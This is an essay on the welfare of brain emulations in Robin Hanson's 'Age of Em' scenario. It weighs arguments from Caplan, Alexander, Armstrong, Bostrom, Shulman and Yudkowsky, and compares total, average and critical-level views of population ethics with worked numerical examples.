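In his 1994 essay *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson predicted that most uploads would come to value life even when it was hard or short. He could say that an em who sincerely values its life is the best judge of it. That view of well-being is respectable, but it makes comforts and smiles unnecessary to the argument, since a wretched em who valued its life would also have a life worth living.

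The objection also weakens the 1994 safeguard, the em's own judgement that a copy's life will be worth living, because ems with the lowest standards make the most copies. Honest mistakes would have the same effect. Suppose ten lawyers would each need 12,000 a year for life to be worth living, but don't know this and guess between 10,500 and 13,500. Even if their guesses are right on average, the lawyer who guesses 10,500 keeps making copies until the wage falls to that level, and the trade fills with copies who earn 1,500 less than they need. This resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize.

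However, a copy who has lived on 10,500 and regrets it will remember this and can refuse the next offer. Over time this should correct false optimism about life on low wages, but not a settled willingness to live badly or indifference to what happens to one's copies.

None of this shows that ems would be unhappy. Bostrom's chapter, as *Superintelligence 18* summarises it, lists several relevant factors: how people feel about work now, how strongly selection would favour those who like it, whether happiness helps people work harder, and the absence of troubles such as injury. Competition will produce happy ems if happy ems do better work, but if happiness makes no difference to the work, neither competition nor ems' willingness to live and copy themselves guarantees that they will be happy.

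### Docility and pain

Caplan expects competition to lead firms to copy the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint. He also expects the ems' owners to keep them as slaves and threaten them with the miseries that Hanson says they need not suffer. In a follow-up at Econlib (2016), he argues that copying would help slaveholders find out how much a worker is capable of, which owners of human slaves often cannot tell. An em's owner could run a few dozen copies under life-or-death incentives, see what they achieve, and then punish any other copy that achieves less.

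These two predictions are somewhat at odds. Someone content to serve needs little threatening, so an economy of robot-like ems might contain much dull contentment and little torture. The dreadful case is a less docile em under threat of pain. But Caplan doesn't think robots can be conscious, so he presumably doesn't believe that even this em would suffer.

Hanson replied that threats of pain seem to work only for the most routine physical labour. Employers who want care, initiative or persuasion rely on other motives, and he doubted that torture would make the world's most productive people more productive in the long run. Caplan countered with the example of Stalin's nuclear scientists, who feared execution if they failed to build a bomb in time. After reading about the economics of slavery, Hanson reported in *My Caplan Turing Test* that slaves in complex jobs were treated less harshly,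 for incentive reasons, and that harsher treatment would not have earned their owners much more.

Low wages also reduce the temptation to enslave anyone. On the invented figures, an owner who stopped paying an em lawyer would save at most 500 a year out of 10,500, or less than 5 per cent. But if threats could get a tenth more work out of the em, they would be worth about twice that saving. So the dispute depends on whether pain makes skilled workers more productive, and Hanson has the better evidence on this. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, he says the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots, and challenges Caplan to name any workers who are.

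Hanson also argues in *Caplan Debate Status* that because the first scans would destroy the brain, the first people scanned must either expect decent treatment as ems or die against their will. This is persuasive about willing pioneers, but it gives little reassurance about the millionth copy, which lives under conditions that its original never agreed to. Ems made before the first successful one may also suffer. In 1994 Hanson expected that most brain models that were not quite good enough, for instance because they handled emotion badly, would go mad or attempt suicide. Poor humans face nothing equivalent, and a fair account of suffering in the em world would have to include these failed models.

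Hanson does not defend his assumption that ems would feel anything at all. He treats Caplan's complaint as one about language, saying that it would have been awkward to write a readable book without calling ems people. That excuses the wording of *The Age of Em*, which mostly describes behaviour, but it does less to support a claim about how good em lives would be. In a rejoinder at Econlib (2016), Caplan accuses Hanson of presenting em life favourably and then, when challenged, saying that he only wants to describe the future accurately. The charge seems fair to the extent that Hanson needs more than a description to show that ems would live well.

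### Minds edited for work

Alexander worries more about what firms would do to the copies than about whom they would copy. Hanson expects that ems will be able to make small changes to their own minds, similar to the effects of psychiatric drugs but without the bodily side effects, and that many may suppress sexual desire to save time. Alexander thinks the changes would go much further. If a contract lawyer's mind wandered to philosophy, the firm could raise her dose of simulated stimulant. It could also take control of her brain's reward centre, which Alexander considers more abject than slavery. He imagines this process ending with workers who never have, or want, a thought about anything except the task in front of them.

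Such an em might feel wonderful. Anyone who equates well-being with pleasure would have to call its life good, but Alexander is horrified mainly by the loss of everything else he values. His objection is therefore partly about whether a life is worth having even if the em enjoys it.

Hanson replies in *Alexander on Age of Em* that competition would preserve more of human nature than Alexander fears. Breaks help even highly motivated workers. A wandering mind finds problems and opportunities that a focused one misses. Love and sex help people form and keep relationships, and workers who attend only to the task often lose out to those who manage their relations with colleagues. He points out that Alexander holds a demanding job and also writes long essays, and says many copies of him, pretty much as he is, would be in demand in an em economy.

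This is a good reply about traits that make people productive, but it doesn't apply to traits that only make life pleasant. A commenter on Hanson's post noted that a firm needs to improve only one em slightly for its copies to take over an industry. An em that did the same work with 10 per cent less processing power would have a huge advantage. If hardware and power made up the full 10,000 a year it costs to run a lawyer, this would save 1,000 a year, twice the gap between wages and running costs. At such thin margins, a small pleasure that used computing power without adding to the work would be very expensive.

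Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, takes this reasoning to its extreme in two scenarios. In "All-Work-And-No-Fun", minds remain conscious but stop doing what people enjoy for its own sake, such as joking, dancing, playing games and making art. These activities helped our ancestors, perhaps as hard-to-fake displays of fitness, like a peacock's tail. But uploads would not need to attract mates, and an auditor could inspect their abilities directly. The work that pays best might then be endless and drab, aimed at improving "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

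In Bostrom's scenario "The Mindless Outsourcers", uploads first rent a specialised module to do their arithmetic, then others to handle language and make decisions about their own lives. Those who insist on doing these things themselves lose out. The eventual result could be a rich and technically brilliant society that contains no conscious being, with "nobody there to benefit". Chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* raises the same possibility for the long run. Bostrom doesn't predict that this will happen, since modules might work well together only in bundles about the size of a human mind. He mainly wants to shake the confidence that evolution leads somewhere good.

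A reader of Caplan's review asked why nobody would remove an em's self-awareness and keep its intellect. Hanson replied that we know of no part of the brain that could be cut out to do this while leaving the rest working. This is reasonable for early ems, since emulation copies brains that nobody fully understands. The reader answered that people would learn how by experimenting on unlimited copies. Hanson's reply to Alexander is also limited to the early em era and offers no long-term assurances. But ems would live through thousands of subjective years during that short era, so they would have a long time to edit themselves.

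### The ending of copies

Many ems in *The Age of Em* exist only for a single task, perhaps for an hour. Whether ending such a copy harms it is a separate question from whether it would spend that hour afraid.

Hanson has a fairly good answer to the worry about fear of death. In his talk *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*, he compares a short-term copy to someone at a party who knows they won't remember it afterwards. The partygoer could think "I'm about to die", or could think only that they will forget the evening. He expects the second attitude to win among ems because it helps them get along. In *Ems Like Alters?* he predicts that groups of close copies will adopt whatever attitudes make the group productive, even if that means being cavalier about ending their members' lives. He similarly told Armstrong that a competitive world contains plenty of death if one defines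 the word broadly, but that terror of death depends on framing and psychology. A copy that panicked near the end of each job would be a poor worker, and firms could easily find one that didn't.

If Hanson is right about this, miserable ems who keep working only because they dread ending should also become rarer, since an em who doesn't mind ending has less reason to put up with a bad life. Competition might still favour ems who endure misery for the sake of their fellow copies.

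Competition would make copies calm about being ended whether or not it harms them, so their calm does not settle whether it does. The harm plausibly depends on what is lost. If a copy is ended after an hour, the original lives on without only that hour's memories, which is rather like forgetting a party. Ending a copy that has lived apart for twenty years looks much more like an ordinary death, because that copy has friends and memories that no other em has.

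Armstrong was chiefly concerned with ems who want to live. Because pay varies, an em that earns its running costs on average will sometimes earn less, and if it has no reserves, it stops running. It could buy insurance, but then it would have to charge more than rivals who went without. In a recession many ems could fall short together, as farmers do in a drought. Unlike starving farmers, they could run very slowly or go into storage until times improve, but storage would amount to death unless someone eventually paid to restart them.

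## Whether very many poor lives make a good future

Even if every em had a life worth living, an em future might be worse than other futures people could have. Hanson and Armstrong disagreed about this in the comments on Armstrong's post about Malthusian copying. Hanson replied that Armstrong seemed to think the typical human life in history, and the typical animal life, had not been worth living. If so, Hanson argued, Armstrong would have to see people like himself as a rare exception, and would mostly want to stop change so that such people stayed dominant.

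Armstrong answered that he would have preferred past people to have better lives, which is different from wanting more of them. He also denied wanting to preserve his own kind, saying he would eagerly accept a future without mathematicians, men, academics, white people or any copy of himself if that avoided the Malthusian outcome.

Another commenter asked Hanson whether people should work to bring his future about or to avoid it. Hanson said it depended on the alternative. Pressed to compare it with life now, he said that nobody really faces that choice, but that adding trillions of ems with lives worth living to the billions of humans who would exist anyway sounded good to him.

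Hanson and Armstrong can both be right, because Hanson compares the ems existing with nobody existing, while Armstrong compares the ems with people who live better. A reader can be glad that medieval peasants existed and still wish there had been half as many, each with twice the land. So Hanson's inference about the past doesn't refute Armstrong, though it does apply to a critic who thinks subsistence lives are too bad to create at all.

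A translator in the same discussion took nearly that position about a much more comfortable life. The translator was 56, had a husband, a cat and a holiday to look forward to, and didn't want to die, but couldn't see why anyone would create another person to live the same 56 years. Hanson needs to show that em lives are worth starting, and wanting to go on living is weak evidence of that.

### Three ways to add up lives

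Philosophers have several ways of ranking outcomes that contain different numbers of people. The total view ranks them by the sum of well-being, so adding lives worth living improves an outcome. The average view ranks them by well-being per person. *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (Mogensen 2023) also discusses the critical-level view, which subtracts a fixed amount, the critical level, from each person's well-being before adding up. An extra life improves the outcome only if its well-being exceeds the critical level. A life between neutral and that level is good for the person who lives it but makes the outcome worse.

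If N people all score s, the neutral point is n, and the critical level is c points above neutral, the population's value is N × (s − n) on the total view, s − n on the average view, and N × (s − n − c) on the critical-level view.

In this example, the choice is between 10 billion people who score 8 out of 10 and 1 trillion who score 3, with all lives equally long for simplicity. The surveys are consistent with a neutral point of either 2 or 4. In both cases, the critical level in the table is 2 points above neutral.

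| Neutral point | View | 10 billion at 8 | 1 trillion at 3 | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Total | 60 billion | 1 trillion | The trillion |
| 2 | Average | 6 | 1 | The 10 billion |
| 2 | Critical level | 40 billion | −1 trillion | The 10 billion |
| 4 | Total | 40 billion | −1 trillion | The 10 billion |
| 4 | Average | 4 | −1 | The 10 billion |
| 4 | Critical level | 20 billion | −3 trillion | The 10 billion |

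In the table, the larger population wins only on the total view with a neutral point of 2. With that neutral point, it would also win on the critical-level view if the critical level were less than about 0.95 points higher. Two rows contain the same sums but describe different situations. In one, the neutral point is 2 and the critical level is above it, so a trillion ems have lives worth living but the world is still worse for containing them. In the other, the neutral point is 4, and the ems themselves would be better off not existing.

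A scale from 0 to 10 also limits how much extreme suffering can count. If the neutral point is 2, the worst possible score is only 2 points below it, so two mildly contented ems, each 1 point above neutral, would offset one in agony. If one em in a hundred suffered so badly that its life counted as 100 points below neutral, the 10 billion sufferers would subtract 1,000 billion points. The other 990 billion ems, at 1 point each, would add only 990 billion. On the total view, this future would be worse than an empty one.

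### The Repugnant Conclusion

On the total view, adding enough people can make up for almost any loss in quality of life. With a neutral point of 2, just over 6 trillion people at 2.01 would be better than the 10 billion at 8. The philosopher Derek Parfit used the name "Repugnant Conclusion" for the claim that, for any population with excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. According to *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online introduction to utilitarianism, this is the most prominent objection to the total view.

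This conclusion is hard to avoid. Suppose the 10 billion people at 8 rise to 8.1 and a trillion people are added at 2.9, with the neutral point still at 2. Everyone already there gains, and the newcomers have lives worth living. Moving all 1.01 trillion people to 3 then raises the total and the average and removes all inequality. If each step is an improvement, the final population is better than the first, and repeating such steps with larger numbers leads to lives barely worth living.

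The average and critical-level views can reject the first step, but they then imply that the world got worse even though nobody in it lost anything. The average view also implies that if everyone's life is dreadful, adding people whose lives are slightly less dreadful is an improvement, because it raises the average.

In *In Defence of Repugnance*, Huemer (2008) accepts the Repugnant Conclusion. He argues that several distorting influences may lie behind the intuition against it, and that the theories designed to avoid it have even stranger consequences. Hanson has described a tendency that could be one such influence, though he didn't apply it to this question. In a 2012 post reprinted in the online collection *Our Thinking*, he argued that people tend to add up values when they look at things in detail but average them when things seem distant. He cited experiments in which people valued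 a very attractive item less when a mildly attractive one was added to it. Readers who picture a trillion poor ems in the distant future may likewise be averaging the value of those lives instead of adding it up.

The LessWrong post *The Very Repugnant Conclusion* recommends the opposite response, which is to enrich a theory that gives morally wrong answers rather than change one's moral judgement. Huemer's suspicion seems reasonable about the numbers, since nobody can picture a trillion lives, but it is less convincing about quality, because people can compare a rich life with a meagre one fairly well.

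Hanson doesn't need the Repugnant Conclusion in its extreme form, because he thinks poor lives are well above the threshold for being worth living. But if copying stops only when ems find life just worth living, the total view gives his case almost no support. The em lawyer who accepts 10,500 a year would then be at the neutral point, and a trillion copies of him would have a total well-being of zero.

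A simple calculation suggests that the total view favours fewer and richer ems than competition would produce. Suppose a fixed total income is split equally among any number of ems, and each em's well-being is proportional to ln(y/m), where y is its income and m is the neutral income. Total well-being is then proportional to ln(y/m)/y, which is greatest when y is about 2.7 times m, or about 28,500 for this lawyer. Extra ems would also add to output, which lowers the best income, but with diminishing returns it stays above the neutral income of 10,500.

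The result is different if copying stops because ems cannot run on less. If the lawyer would find life worth living on 3,000 but costs 10,000 to run, the best income would be about 8,200. That is less than he needs to run, so the total view would favour as many ems as the available income could support.

### Three comparisons

If the alternative is a world without ems, "Poor Folks Do Smile" gives Hanson real support. The argument works on the total view if the ems' lives are worth living on balance and nobody else loses. It fails on the average view, because adding a trillion ems with a welfare level of 3 to a world of 10 billion humans at level 8 lowers the average to about 3.05, even if every human stays at 8. In his comment to the LessWrong reader, Hanson also assumed that the humans would live about as well either way. But he forecasts that their wages would fall, so people without assets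 could lose a great deal.

The post offers almost no support for preferring a large population of poor ems to a smaller, richer one, which is the alternative closest to Armstrong's preference. In *Lift Up Your Eyes*, Hanson grants that poor lives have less joy and satisfaction than rich ones. To prefer the poorer population, he needs the total view, and that population must be sufficiently larger. Whether anyone could limit copying is a separate question, but if they could, the fact that poor people smile would not be a reason against doing so.

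Hanson gave a different answer to a reader in *Superintelligence 18* who wanted abundance for everyone. He said this would require strong limits on population growth, and so would mean abundance for people who already exist and the worst possible poverty for those who do not yet exist. Since someone who never exists isn't poor, the remark has force only for people who already think that failing to create a good life is a loss.

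Many people don't think that adding happy lives makes a future better. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) quote the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people." They point out that a strict version of this view would give us no moral reason to limit climate change for future generations. A weaker version, which only gives extra weight to people who already exist, is easier to accept but does not rule out creating ems.

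The total view again supports Hanson if the alternative to an em future is human extinction. In *On Disowning Descendants* he adds that an em era might be far better able to prevent the extinction of civilisation. On the average view, the two outcomes could be equally good if the average includes people who have died. For example, if past people's welfare averaged 3, adding a trillion ems at 3 would leave the average for all of history unchanged.

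Mogensen reaches a much more negative conclusion on the critical-level view. Hanson expects short-lived copies to perform most of the labor, and even a delightful hour contains too little well-being to reach any critical level high enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Eighty years at 1 point above neutral add up to 80 point-years, while an hour at 6 points above neutral adds up to less than a thousandth of a point-year. Mogensen concludes that on this view Hanson's future looks like a moral catastrophe. This conclusion depends on counting each copy as a separate person, and he admits that identity is unclear here. If a copy's hour is instead part of the longer life of the em it came from, most of the reason for calling this future a catastrophe no longer applies.

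### Quality over number in a very large universe

In *For The People Who Are Still Alive*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded LessWrong, gives an unusual reason to prefer fewer and better lives. He thinks physics suggests the universe is large compared with the number of possible people, because space may be infinite and quantum events may split the world into many branches. If so, every plausible person exists somewhere. Declining to create someone here then does not deprive them of existence, and it only makes them more likely to be born in a richer region.

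Yudkowsky imagines one baby born in an unhappy region for every 999 born in happy ones. The happy regions could create ten times as many babies, each with a tenth of the quality of life, which would raise the share of at least somewhat happy babies from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent. He thinks they shouldn't, unless perhaps the unhappy regions are very bad. He argues that people who already exist here have a stronger claim on our help, because we cannot undo their birth but can still give them a good future.

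Yudkowsky admits to being confused about how to count copies and possible observers, and his commenters found real difficulties. Hanson objected that the evidence shows the universe is large, but not that it is large enough to contain every possible person. He also asked how anyone could change the share of their future selves who are happy if the chance of each self existing is fixed. Carl Shulman argued that someone concerned with such proportions should mostly run copies of rare and exotic minds, whose proportions are easier to change, and would almost entirely neglect the people around us. Yudkowsky replied that his point did not depend on the details. If other regions of the universe supply variety, he can worry less about numbers here and more about average quality of life. This preference is coherent and doesn't require him to think that poor lives are not worth living, but it relies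 on uncertain cosmology.

### Disowning descendants

Hanson compares people who reject the em future to parents who disown a son for refusing to fight in a war or for working for a cigarette maker. Before disowning him, Hanson says, they should study his life and ask whether patriotism or opposition to smoking is really one of their core values or only an opinion they picked up. Foragers have often despised farmers, and farmers have despised industrial life, so our own distaste for ems may be equally parochial. He advises critics to find out what ems would enjoy and take pride in, and what they would criticise about us. If the critics still object, he "cannot confidently say" that they are wrong.

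This is good advice for anyone who dislikes ems for being strange. It applies less well to Armstrong, who welcomed strange descendants and objected to how badly they might live. The son also already exists, while critics of the em future are asking which descendants to have. A couple who postpone having children until they can afford them aren't disowning anyone. Selection would also make the ems' own views a biased guide.

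### Cheap lives that are not poor

So far the choice has been between many poor lives and fewer rich ones. Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds might gain far more well-being than humans from the same resources. In one of their examples, the energy that supports a human for a month could support ten digital minds for a year. Faster minds could also fit more experience into the same time.

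Digital minds could also feel greater pleasure than humans do. Human enjoyment fades through boredom and tolerance, and designers could weaken both. Evolution may also have made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chance of having more offspring, while no single meal affects that chance as much. A designed mind would not need this imbalance. Early ems would inherit it from the brains they copy, and removing it might change them so much that they were no longer the same people.

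If the trillion ems in the example scored 8 with the same resources that gave them 3, their future would be better than that of the 10 billion on the total view and equally good on the average view. It would also be better on the critical-level view, with either neutral point. There would also be little need to sacrifice existing humans. Shulman and Bostrom consider giving digital minds 99.99 per cent of resources and humans 0.01 per cent. This would be almost as good on the total view as giving digital minds everything, and it could still leave humans very rich, because digital minds would produce so much wealth.

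Like Hanson, Shulman and Bostrom think copying could push wages towards the cost of running a machine. They warn that digital minds could also produce misery very efficiently. An em's quality of life on low pay would depend heavily on how its designers had shaped its capacity for pleasure and pain.
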